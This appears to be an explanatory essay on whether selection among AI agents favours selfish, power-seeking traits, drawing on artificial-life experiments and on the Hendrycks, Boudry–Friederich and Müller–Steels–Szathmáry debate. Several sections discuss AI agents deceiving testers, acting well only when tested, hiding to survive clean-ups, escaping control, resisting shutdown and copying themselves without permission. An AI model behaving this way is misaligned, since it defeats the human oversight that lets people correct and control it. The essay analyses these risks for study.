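# Does selection among AI agents favour selfish traits? The evidence from artificial life

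## Selection, selfishness and digital organisms

Natural selection is change in a population caused by inherited differences that affect how many copies each variant leaves. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it does not require cells or genes. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life have produced it in populations of computer programs that copy themselves.

The idea now also appears in a debate about artificial intelligence. AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and companies and users copy some of them and drop others. Some researchers expect this competition to favour agents that are selfish and gather power. Others answer that people choose which systems to copy, or that the outcome depends on how the population of agents is organised. The artificial-life experiments are relevant because researchers have observed selection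 acting on software in them. Understanding these experiments requires some evolutionary theory and some knowledge of how the programs work.

### The conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (inheritance). Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while all three hold. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

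A small example shows how much a slight difference can do. Suppose a computer holds 1,000 self-copying programs, 990 of type B and 10 of type A. Each B leaves on average 1.0 copies in the next generation and each A leaves 1.1, after which the parents disappear. One generation later there are 990 Bs and 11 As, and A's share has crept from 1% to 1.1%. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives the general rule in a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, under its usual name, the replicator dynamics:

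p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

Here p is A's present share, p′ is its share a generation later, and W_A and W_B are the average numbers of copies that each type leaves. Applying the rule over and over gives these shares:

| Generation | Share of type A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 50 | 54.2% |
| 75 | 92.8% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

Each generation, the ratio of As to Bs is multiplied by W_A/W_B, which is 1.1 here. A cap on the total number of programs does not change this factor as long as As and Bs are equally likely to be deleted. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, A still takes over, but it needs 462 generations instead of 49 to make up more than half the population.

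The example assumes that the two copying rates are fixed, but they often change. If A's extra tenth of a copy depends on something the Bs provide, A's advantage shrinks as Bs become rare, and A may stop spreading well short of 100%. Lewontin thought that this kind of selection, where success depends on who else is in the population, was common and perhaps the usual kind.

Inheritance can also spoil the prediction. Godfrey-Smith points out that all three conditions can hold while nothing changes. Take two large and two small individuals. The large pair leaves three offspring and the small pair one, but one of the three is small, so the next generation again has two of each. The Price equation, a more general bookkeeping of evolutionary change, separates the two effects:

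ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

Z is the trait, W is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average, and ΔZ̄ is the change in the average trait. The first term on the right measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second measures how far offspring depart from their parents, with more weight on parents who have more offspring. If large counts as 2 and small as 1, the terms are +0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so for software the second term should stay small unless someone alters the copies.

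### Selfishness and power-seeking

A trait is evolutionarily selfish if it increases the number of copies of its carrier at the expense of copies of others, whatever the carrier wants. Biologists also define altruism by its effect on reproduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an altruistic act lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises that of others, and need not be consciously intended to help. Motivational selfishness, by contrast, means acting for one's own benefit without intrinsic concern for others.

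A parent's care for a child can be unselfish in motive but selfish in the evolutionary sense. The parent may want only the child's good, but the care helps pass on the parent's own genes, and when food is short, feeding this child leaves less for a neighbour's child. Piccinini and Schulz argue more generally that psychological altruism can be evolutionarily selfish, or good for both sides, depending on how it raises the helper's reproductive success. A selfish motive can also lead to evolutionarily altruistic behaviour, as when a surgeon who operates purely for the fee, and works too hard to have children, saves patients who go on to raise families.

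So any argument from "selection favours evolutionarily selfish agents" to "agents will care only about themselves" also needs evidence that, in the case at hand, agents with that motive are more successful at copying themselves.

The evolutionary sense of "selfish" includes harm to others because, if it meant only "good at leaving copies", selection would favour selfishness by definition and no experiment could test whether it does. In the unlimited broth, the faster strain does not harm the slower one. In a full computer memory, though, every new copy displaces an old one, so almost any successful trait looks slightly selfish. The most informative cases are cheats, variants that benefit from others' cooperation without contributing to it.

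Power-seeking is acquiring resources or control beyond what an assigned task needs. An agent that is assigned to sort a company's invoices and obtains administrator passwords for the whole network is seeking power, even if its only aim is to sort invoices better. Power-seeking therefore need not be motivationally selfish. It is evolutionarily selfish if the extra access leads to more copies of the agent and fewer of its rivals, but not if the company notices and deletes the agent, leaving fewer copies of it.

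The programs in the classic artificial-life experiments are far too simple to have motives, and the simplest have no assigned task to go beyond. Their evolution is direct evidence about evolutionary selfishness, but drawing conclusions about the motives of AI agents, or about whether they seek power, requires a further argument.

### How a digital organism works

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors and competes for memory or processor time. Its genome is its list of instructions. A processor, usually a simulated one, carries out these instructions one at a time, keeping its place with a marker called the instruction pointer. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* compares processor time to the energy that living things use, and memory to the material they organise.

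The programs reproduce using a copy loop. In Ray's version, a program first finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and allocates a free block of memory of that size. It then copies one instruction into the new block, subtracts one from the count of instructions left to copy, and checks whether the count has reached zero. If not, it moves its reading and writing positions forward by one and repeats the loop. When the count reaches zero, the program executes a "divide" instruction, and the new block becomes an independent organism with its own instruction pointer.

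Variation comes from errors that the experimenter builds in. Ray generally set the copying process to flip one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so a program 80 instructions long would produce roughly one altered offspring in every 12 to 31. Bits anywhere in memory also flipped at random, about once per 10,000 instructions executed, and instructions occasionally misfired, for example by adding two to a number instead of one. Most changes are harmful, but *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) notes that an occasional mutant has higher fitness than its parent, and selection can then favour it.

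Digital organisms therefore literally meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Biologists have still disagreed about what follows from this, and O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, collected some of their views. Francisco Ayala objected that computers "can give you only what you put in". Thomas Ray regarded his programs as a second instance of evolution rather than a model of the first. Richard Lenski, who works on bacteria as well as programs, called such programs both an instance of evolution and a model of it. Ray granted that such systems could not be used to find out why the dinosaurs died out. They can show what selection can do under known conditions. This evidence is more modest but still useful, because experimenters can vary the conditions and run everything again.

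### Tierra

Ray built the Tierra system at the University of Delaware at the start of the 1990s. Ofria and Wilke recount in *Avida* that in an earlier system, Core World, which Steen Rasmussen created in 1990, programs began copying code into one another until none could copy itself properly. To prevent this, Ray gave each organism a block of memory that no other organism could write to, plus a second block for the offspring it was building.

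He protected writing only. Any program in Tierra may read another's code, and may execute it.

In ordinary machine code, a jump names an exact address, and a random change almost always breaks the program. For Tierra, Ray wrote a more forgiving language of 32 instructions for a simulated computer, which also meant that his organisms could not get loose on real machines. In this language, a short pattern of do-nothing instructions follows each jump, and the system searches outward through memory for the nearest complementary pattern. A program reaches its own copying routine this way. But the search continues past the program's own block, generally extending 200 to 400 instructions, so the program can land in a neighbour's copying routine and run that instead. The design therefore allows parasites, cheats that depend on another organism's machinery or resources to reproduce, although Ray wrote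 none.

The shared memory usually held about 60,000 instructions, and Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself. Two routines govern the competition. The "slicer" gives each program a short turn on the processor. If all turns are equally long, selection favours small programs because they finish copying themselves sooner. Making turns proportional to program length makes selection neutral as to size. The "reaper" starts when memory is about 80% full and deletes the program at the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, so a program's risk of deletion generally rises with age. Programs that make errors move forward and tend to be deleted early, while those that manage certain difficult instructions can move back.

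### Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, after Adami had tried to make Tierra's organisms evolve solutions to mathematical problems. Each Avida organism is a simulated computer with its own processor and protected memory, so it cannot run a neighbour's code as a Tierran program can. Parasites can exist in Avida only if researchers add a way for one program to live inside another.

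The organisms compete for space. According to the International Society for Artificial Life, they occupy cells on a lattice, and each offspring goes into a nearby cell and replaces whatever was there. Researchers can instead put offspring in random cells, which makes the population well-mixed, meaning any member is equally likely to meet any other.

Adami told O'Neill that the most important difference between Avida and Tierra was that Avida's organisms could earn rewards. An Avida organism can take in numbers, process them and output a result. If the result matches a task on the experimenter's list, the organism earns extra processor time. The tasks are typically logic functions, such as AND, which compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever both have a 1. The organisms have only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives the reverse of AND, so they must combine NANDs to produce the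 other functions.

Selection favours doing a task only if the reward outweighs the processing time the task uses. The lab book for Avida-ED, the classroom version of Avida, defines fitness as the rate at which an organism acquires energy divided by the energy needed to produce an offspring. In a hypothetical example, an organism needs 400 processor cycles to copy itself, and a mutant spends 20 more on a logic task. If the task doubles the mutant's supply of cycles, it produces an offspring in the time its parent takes to run 210 cycles, so it reproduces nearly twice as fast. If the bonus is only 3%, the mutant needs the time its parent takes to run about 408 cycles, so it loses to organisms that don't do the task.

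### Implicit and experimenter-defined fitness

Tierra and Avida differ in what determines reproductive success. In Tierra, fitness is implicit, meaning that success depends only on how well an organism copies itself and survives. Fitness is experimenter-defined when success depends on a score or reward that a person has chosen. The purest case is the genetic algorithm, an older problem-solving technique. As Ofria and Wilke describe it, a computer generates random candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps a selection of the better ones, varies them and repeats. The candidates do not copy themselves. Avida, as researchers mostly use it, falls in between, because its organisms must still copy themselves but can do so much faster by earning rewards.

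Ray wrote that selection by criteria fixed in advance "can never be as creative as natural selection", because free organisms would find ways of exploiting one another that no designer would think of. He was partly making the case for his own system, and people can still influence selection when fitness is implicit. Ray did not choose a trait to reward, but he set the length of the processor turns, which could favour small programs or large ones, and he let programs execute each other's code.

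But an experimenter who does reward a trait rewards only what the test can detect. In Avida, any organism whose output matches the task gets extra processor time, regardless of how it produced that output.

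## The view that competition will make AI agents selfish

Like Avida's experimenters, companies that choose between AI agents can reward only what they notice. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition makes this dangerous. He expects firms and armies to copy the agents that get the best results, and he thinks these will often be agents that deceive people, gather power and have few scruples.

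His argument has two premises, that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers work hard to prevent it. A careful developer can make its own agents considerate, but they will become a shrinking share of all agents if a rival's less considerate agents spread faster.

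### Why AI agents would be under selection

Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They will vary because an army, a marketing department and a private user will each adapt an agent with different goals and prohibitions. They will differ in fitness, by which he means how widely a system spreads, because people adopt some products and abandon others. An agent can spread by being useful, but also by only seeming useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. Being hard to switch off also helps it spread, as when a company's daily operations depend on it.

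Hendrycks counts more than file copying as inheritance, which he calls retention. Developers adapt old models, imitate rivals' successful designs, and reuse datasets and training environments even when they train a new model from scratch. Any of these makes the next generation resemble the last, and Hendrycks points out that the Price equation requires only resemblance.

This makes the condition easy to meet, but it also weakens the prediction. A developer who retrains a model between generations can push its traits in any direction. That push belongs to the equation's second term, which can cancel the effect of selection. Hendrycks's appendix states the conditions more exactly and requires that inheritance be free of this kind of bias. The prediction therefore depends heavily on whether training removes selfish traits, leaves them alone or adds to them, and we can learn that only from evidence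 about training.

Hendrycks finds the same three conditions in musical genres, car designs and legal systems, but he doesn't claim that everything that evolves is dangerous. He worries about AI agents because they can act on the world and adjust their behaviour, and because he expects selection on them to be strong. He thinks it will be strong if AI systems change quickly, many different ones exist and their owners compete hard. Anyone who expects selection to be negligible has to explain why those things won't happen.

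### How competition would favour fewer scruples

In Hendrycks's main scenario, companies give agents broad assignments, such as designing a new car, together with restrictions such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes the restriction to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. It may seldom do so, but when it does, it outperforms its rivals, and other companies copy it.

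Whether rule-breaking agents spread depends on how often people catch them, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a law-abiding agent leaves 1.0 copies per round and a rule-breaking agent leaves 1.05, except that in a fraction q of rounds people catch the rule-breaking agent and delete it before it leaves any. It then leaves 1.05 × (1 − q) copies on average, so it spreads if q is below about 4.8% and declines if q is above that. Fairly modest policing can therefore remove the advantage of breaking rules, as long as agents that are caught really are deleted before they can leave copies.

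Hendrycks expects the policing to weaken. If an agent's work has needed no correction for months or years, its owner will stop checking it, because checks cost money that competitors aren't spending. People may even take risks that they fully recognise. He imagines wartime leaders who believe they are certain to lose without autonomous AI weapons, and who might well accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

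His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models picked up abilities that their developers had not planned or foreseen. With each change, developers gained performance and lost some of their ability to understand and predict the system.

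This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is much weaker evidence about selfishness, since a system can be opaque without exploiting anyone. Developers also didn't always have a transparent alternative that did the same job. Hendrycks says, for example, that a traditional rule-based program could hardly have written a speech in the style of Barack Obama. He also asserts that the desire for performance is outweighing the economic incentives for safety, but he doesn't measure either.

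### What "selfish" means in the argument

Hendrycks calls an organism or AI agent selfish if it behaves in ways that help to spread the information it carries, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A worker bee that stings an intruder and dies is altruistic if we compare individual bees, but selfish by this definition, because its death protects the queen and siblings, which carry much of the same genetic information. For the same reason, Hendrycks usually describes AI systems that help one another but not humans as selfish.

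This affects which experiments could count against his view. He expects AI agents to cooperate among themselves, so he would predict that digital organisms evolve to help their relatives. His prediction about humans is closer to the question of whether one lineage will come to live at the expense of another, unrelated one.

His examples use the word very broadly. They include an agent that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no idea what a human is, and agents so charming that users would be outraged if anyone deleted them. If selfishness includes this much ordinary commercial success, selection plausibly favours it, but that conclusion is less alarming. Yet in the paper's introduction, he says that selfish agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, a claim about motives that the evolutionary argument doesn't establish.

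Hendrycks distinguishes selfishness from power-seeking. An agent that hoards resources may not survive alone, and it might leave more copies by sharing those resources with its offspring. He still expects power-seeking to help AI agents spread in practice, because an agent with more influence and resources serves its creator better and can persuade or pressure people to keep using it. This is a forecast about the conditions AI agents will face, and it could be wrong even if selection favours selfishness.

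### Why cooperation might not extend to humans

Evolution has also produced much cooperation, and Hendrycks considers several ways this might protect people. One is reciprocity, in which individuals help those who are likely to return the favour, or help others because doing so earns them a good reputation. He expects this to work only while humans have something to offer. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because they get little in return, and AI systems far more capable than humans might likewise gain little from cooperating with us.

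Very unequal partnerships do exist. The algae inside reef-building corals give the coral up to 90% of the organic material they make by photosynthesis, and get shelter and compounds they need in return. Hendrycks suggests that people could design AI systems to depend on human wellbeing to function. He doubts that this would last, because a variant that lost the dependence would be more efficient.

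Kin selection, the process by which helping relatives can spread a trait, offers humans even less. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, says that selection favours helping when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient (both measured in offspring) and r is their relatedness, meaning how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helper's heritable trait than a random member of the competing population. Hendrycks's wording reverses the inequality, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. In a population of many different agents, two copies of the same agent have an r of 1, so selection favours one helping the other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. A human carries none of an AI agent's code. With r at zero, no benefit to the human can make up for even a small cost to the agent. Hendrycks concludes that kin selection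 would make AI agents favour one another over us.

Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate. But Hendrycks thinks a group of humans and AI agents would fail to outcompete groups made up only of AI agents unless the humans added something. Groups whose members cooperate with each other can also be brutal towards outsiders, as chimpanzee groups are.

The arguments about reciprocity and group selection both assume that people will have little left to contribute. Today people own the computers and pay for the electricity, so AI agents that lose human support can lose the ability to run. Hendrycks is writing about a time when AI agents no longer depend on people in this way. Whether that time comes depends on what AI systems can do and who controls the resources they need, and evolutionary theory can't settle either question.

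### Why deliberate selection might fail

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that people select AI systems on purpose, much as they domesticated animals. Hendrycks had already given several reasons to doubt that such selection would be enough.

One problem is that tests can be fooled. The United States government wanted cars with low emissions, but Volkswagen installed software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. An AI agent that could tell when it was being tested might also behave well only during the test. Hendrycks takes a second example from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect punishment, and so survive to pass on their inclinations.

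In the calculation above, this is a looser agent with a lower q. Punishment favours both honest agents and skilled cheats over clumsy cheats. Whether honest agents or skilled cheats become more numerous depends on how hard it is to cheat without getting caught, and on how much an agent gives up to conceal its cheating.

Hendrycks also thinks competition limits which traits people can select. A developer who removes a profitable but selfish trait may lose customers to one who keeps it. And once businesses depend on an agent, removing it becomes expensive even if everyone agrees it has undesirable traits.

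Finally, he questions the distinction between artificial and natural selection. If a company picks an agent because it would otherwise lose its market, he thinks competition has effectively determined the choice. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

Hendrycks is right that a manager's formal power to choose can hide how little choice there is. But customers, courts and regulators are also part of a company's environment, and they can make a deceptive agent a commercial disaster. We can't tell which traits the process will favour just by calling it natural selection. Hendrycks thinks people can change the outcome, and recommends safety research and international cooperation to reduce the competitive pressure.

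### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026, gives a similar warning based on evolutionary biology. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is known for his work on major transitions in evolution. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution.

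They distinguish two settings. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls copying. Breeder scenarios already exist. The Brighter Side of News's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which vary the written instructions for a language model and keep the versions that score best, and AutoML-Zero, which evolves learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations.

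Real cases may fall in between. A company might approve an agent and then let it launch modified copies of itself when it has too much work. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

Müller and his co-authors accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, as the biologist Rob Brooks reports in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, but they worry that this control won't last. Farmers bred cattle for traits that didn't affect how easily people could control their reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive its overseers and escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues more generally that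 any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running on the internet, and 1,000 of them carry a trait that helps them hide. A clean-up deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones, leaving 999 ordinary copies and 500 hidden ones. The share of copies with the hiding trait has risen from 0.1% to 33%. If the survivors multiply back to a million in those proportions, a second identical clean-up leaves about 167,000 hidden copies and fewer than 700 ordinary ones.

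The argument is sound, but it holds only if a variant can hide, its offspring inherit the trait, and the survivors can keep copying themselves. If no copy can run without a person's approval, the population never grows back. This helps explain the paper's proposal for complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

Their strongest claim is that in ecosystem scenarios, cheats, parasites, deception and manipulation "reliably" evolve once systems replicate selfishly, even if the systems are very simple. Manipulation doesn't require high intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things, because an AI system could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

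Proponents of this view cite biology and decades of experiments with digital evolution, including Ray's Tierra. The descendants of Tierra's single ancestor included parasites, hosts that were immune to them, and parasites that got around the immunity, so parasitism can evolve from a very simple start. To say that it does so "reliably" is a much bigger claim. Ray let every program run its neighbours' code, and parasites might not evolve at all in a world that didn't allow this. Deception and manipulation need separate evidence, because a program can use another's copying routine without misleading it.

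### Whether dangerous selection has already begun

Hendrycks and Müller's group answer this differently. Hendrycks places the loss of human control in the future, but he thinks the selection leading there already happens whenever companies choose AI systems under competitive pressure. The *PNAS* paper treats much of the same activity as breeding. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the paper's breeder examples include techniques from cutting-edge AI development. Müller's group thinks the ecosystem scenario may arrive soon.

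Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) kept to this position in *Reply to Boudry* in July. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They call this "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it opens the way to an ecosystem scenario.

Hendrycks's disagreement with the *PNAS* paper is partly about words, since he counts a company's choice as natural selection if competition forces it. It is also about what has to go wrong for selfish agents to spread. In Hendrycks's account, no agent needs to copy itself, because companies can spread selfish agents by buying them. If people approved every copy, that would meet the main demand in the *PNAS* paper, but Hendrycks would still worry if those people were competing with one another.

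The two papers aren't fully independent either. Müller and his co-authors cite Hendrycks to support their claim that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

### Which premises digital evolution can test

Almost all of the premises are empirical, and experiments with digital organisms can test some of them. The main exception is the premise that a company's choice under pressure counts as natural selection, which is a matter of definition.

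| Premise | Can digital evolution test it? |
|---|---|
| AI agents vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates | No. Digital organisms meet these conditions by design, so the evidence has to come from AI development |
| Competing companies and armies favour agents with fewer scruples | No. This needs evidence about what buyers choose and what happens to agents that people catch |
| Self-copying programs reliably evolve cheating and parasitism | Yes, if researchers run many worlds with different rules |
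| Cooperation rarely extends to unrelated partners with little to offer | Partly. Researchers can vary relatedness and benefits, but not find out what humans will have to offer |
| Selecting for good behaviour also favours hidden bad behaviour | Partly. Researchers can reward a trait and see what evolves, but simple programs may lack the means to recognise a test |
| Imperfect control over copying selects for escape | Yes, in programs that can evolve a way to avoid deletion |
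| Agents that behave selfishly will also have selfish motives | No, at least not with organisms too simple to have motives |
| AI systems will soon copy themselves, with inherited variation, outside human control | No. This is a forecast about technology and security |

Hendrycks's argument relies most on the premise about companies and armies, which experiments with digital organisms can't test. The *PNAS* paper relies more on the premise about cheating and parasitism, which those experiments could prove wrong.

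## The view that AI systems are bred by people

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competing companies will favour unscrupulous agents. They accept that AI systems can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. But they think AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw.

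### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions separate processes that count as natural selection from those that don't. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith treated natural selection as a matter of degree. He described a "Darwinian space", in which every evolving population has a position along several dimensions. Textbook cases lie in one region and marginal cases further away.

One dimension is the accuracy of copying, which has to be high enough to preserve an advantage but not so high that nothing new appears. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. In a smooth landscape, small changes to an organism make small differences to its reproductive success. Ordinary machine code has a rough landscape, which is why Ray replaced it in Tierra. Populations also differ in reproductive specialisation. Humans reproduce only through eggs and sperm, while slime moulds have no clear division between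 reproductive cells and the rest. Finally, populations differ in how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than its circumstances. If an AI agent spreads mainly because it comes installed on new office computers, selection on its traits is weak.

Boudry and Friederich concentrate on two more dimensions, how traits are inherited and whether intelligent agents direct the process. Inheritance is vertical when traits come only from parents and horizontal when they also come from contemporaries, as when a company borrows a rival's technique. With horizontal transfer, a useful trait can spread without its original lineage displacing any other, so the trait is less tied to that lineage. Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension of all. People can direct variation by designing changes they expect to work, and they can direct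 selection by choosing what to keep. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection has the larger effect, since a breeder's choices can shape a population even when its variation is random.

Wild bacteria, dogs and commercial AI systems differ on these dimensions:

| | Wild bacteria | Dog breeding | Commercial AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation, genes from other bacteria | Random mutation, mixing of parents' genes | Mostly developers' deliberate changes, some of them large |
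| Route of inheritance | Vertical, with much horizontal transfer | Vertical | Vertical, with much horizontal transfer |
| What determines success | Survival and growth, with nobody choosing | Breeders' preferences | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |
| Who controls copying | Nobody | Breeders | Companies, and also users where a model's files are public |

Bacteria are less typical of Darwinian evolution than dogs in that they pick up genes from unrelated neighbours. If anything, this makes them more dangerous. Brooks explains in Open Forum that bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance from other lineages without waiting for the right mutation. Müller's group argues that a language model could similarly predict which functions it needs to survive and find code that provides them. So a process can be far from typical Darwinian evolution and still do harm. Boudry and Friederich's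 reassurance depends on the last two rows of the table, which cover who chooses and who controls copying.

### Breeding and selfishness

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, and Boudry and Friederich base their main argument on them too. Culling dogs that bite people satisfies Lewontin's conditions because dogs vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and placid dogs leave more puppies. The resulting dogs are meek and obedient. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats are a doubtful case because most choose their own mates.

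According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He defines it broadly enough to include dog breeding, then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody does the selecting. They would accept either definition if he used it consistently. This is a fair criticism of his appeal to biology, but it doesn't affect his other argument, that companies would themselves prefer an agent that breaks rules profitably.

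In the evolutionary sense, even a docile dog can be selfish, since its docility may win it a kennel place at another dog's expense. Boudry and Friederich grant that cocker spaniel genes could be described as manipulating people through cuteness, but they find the description pointless when breeders' taste already explains the floppy ears. They deny that such a dog will be selfish in another sense, by trying to dominate people or live at their expense.

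They also don't claim that whatever people breed is safe. Its safety depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of the systems' reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich think the signs are good for commercial AI. OpenAI's staff made the decisions that led to the successor of its language model GPT-4, which did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies of GPT-4. The two expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance. Boudry adds that companies, regulators and consumers all push for obedient and helpful systems, so much that the systems become annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. Sycophancy fits his case poorly, though, because users may reward flattery, as Hendrycks feared, without wanting a system that flatters them.

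### What markets select for

Markets can produce results that nobody in them intended, so developers' good intentions may not be enough. Boudry and Friederich answer this concern with the history of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer. An airline that neglects security risks its own survival. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious lapses, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also report that nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources in deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

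These cases show that competition need not erode safety, as Hendrycks acknowledges. How far they apply to AI depends on who gets hurt. Airline passengers can die in a crash, so they have a reason to avoid a careless airline. In Hendrycks's scenario, a firm gains from an agent that breaks the law and harms strangers, so the firm's customers may have no reason to leave. Nuclear power is the closer parallel, since an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity. Its regulation has been so strict that some analysts consider it excessive.

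Boudry and Friederich also make their claim conditional, saying that competition is compatible with safety provided that customers, regulators and courts penalise danger. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors because it has many uses and can fail in many ways. But they see no reason why this difficulty would favour selfishness in particular, and they expect wide use to bring many kinds of testing.

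### If AI systems go feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one case. A domesticated animal goes feral when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. AI systems that copied themselves with variation and without supervision would be in the same position. Müller's group calls this an ecosystem scenario. Boudry and Friederich would expect many generations of competition for processing time and money to produce systems that strive to survive and resist attempts to switch them off. They call this a grave danger to human societies.

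They add that intelligent systems that escaped might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That is possible, but it is not very reassuring, because the selectors would then be AI systems with whatever preferences they happened to have.

By 2026 Boudry thought it plausible that some AI systems would eventually go feral, through accident or malice, but he did not expect catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning for good, and he thought obedient AI systems would help people hunt down feral ones. Breeding may also leave its products poorly equipped for life in the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, although some return to the wild successfully.

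Boudry also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But AI systems may compete with people rather than live off them, and a competitor may not need its rivals to survive. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI systems and people share some resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert some of the resources people need to live. Boudry grants that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but replies that feral AI systems, unlike early humans, would have to contend with domesticated ones.

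### Many uncoordinated breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry found the domestication argument too reassuring. Boudry answered them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and condensed his answer into a letter to *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller and colleagues replied in the journal on 2 July 2026, and Boudry then responded again in *What Does AI Want?*

One objection to this view is that anyone can download, change and pass on the files of some models, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller's group thinks this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry, who quotes the objection, replies that having many breeders is different from having none. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, often without meaning to. He thinks varied preferences also make it less likely that AI systems will all become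 selfish, just as different breeders took dogs in different directions.

Yet dogs of nearly every breed tolerate people, because nearly every breeder wanted that. Selectors with different aims still push in the same direction on any preference they share. Suppose a thousand users want a thousand different skills, but each makes 5% more copies of a persuasive agent than of an equally skilled one that isn't persuasive. By the replicator rule, persuasive agents would grow from 1% to 57% of all agents in 100 rounds, although no user set out to breed persuaders. A selfish trait could spread in the same way if it led users to make more copies of the agents that had it, across many uses.

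Selection also continues after a company releases a system. The company may have selected for docility, but Müller's group notes that a platform may then select for whatever keeps people engaged or gets past filters, and adversaries may select for skill at attacks. Boudry agrees, but says that people are still doing the breeding, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. This reply preserves the analogy but concedes that breeders can produce systems that are bad for almost everyone else. Whether people are doing the selecting still affects the remedy, because a government can hold a platform responsible for what it selects, while an open ecosystem has nobody to hold responsible.

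### Breeding for ability

Müller's group also objects that AI developers, unlike farmers, breed for cognitive ability, which may weaken control. Under the Price equation, selection for ability lowers average controllability only if the more able systems tend to be less controllable. Suppose a developer tests four AI systems for ability alone, makes two copies of each of the two best performers and drops the others. If the best performers score 6 and 8 out of ten for controllability and the other two score 8 and 10, the covariance between controllability and relative number of copies is −1. Average controllability falls from 8 to 7, though the developer never selected against it. If ability and controllability are unrelated, the average stays at 8.

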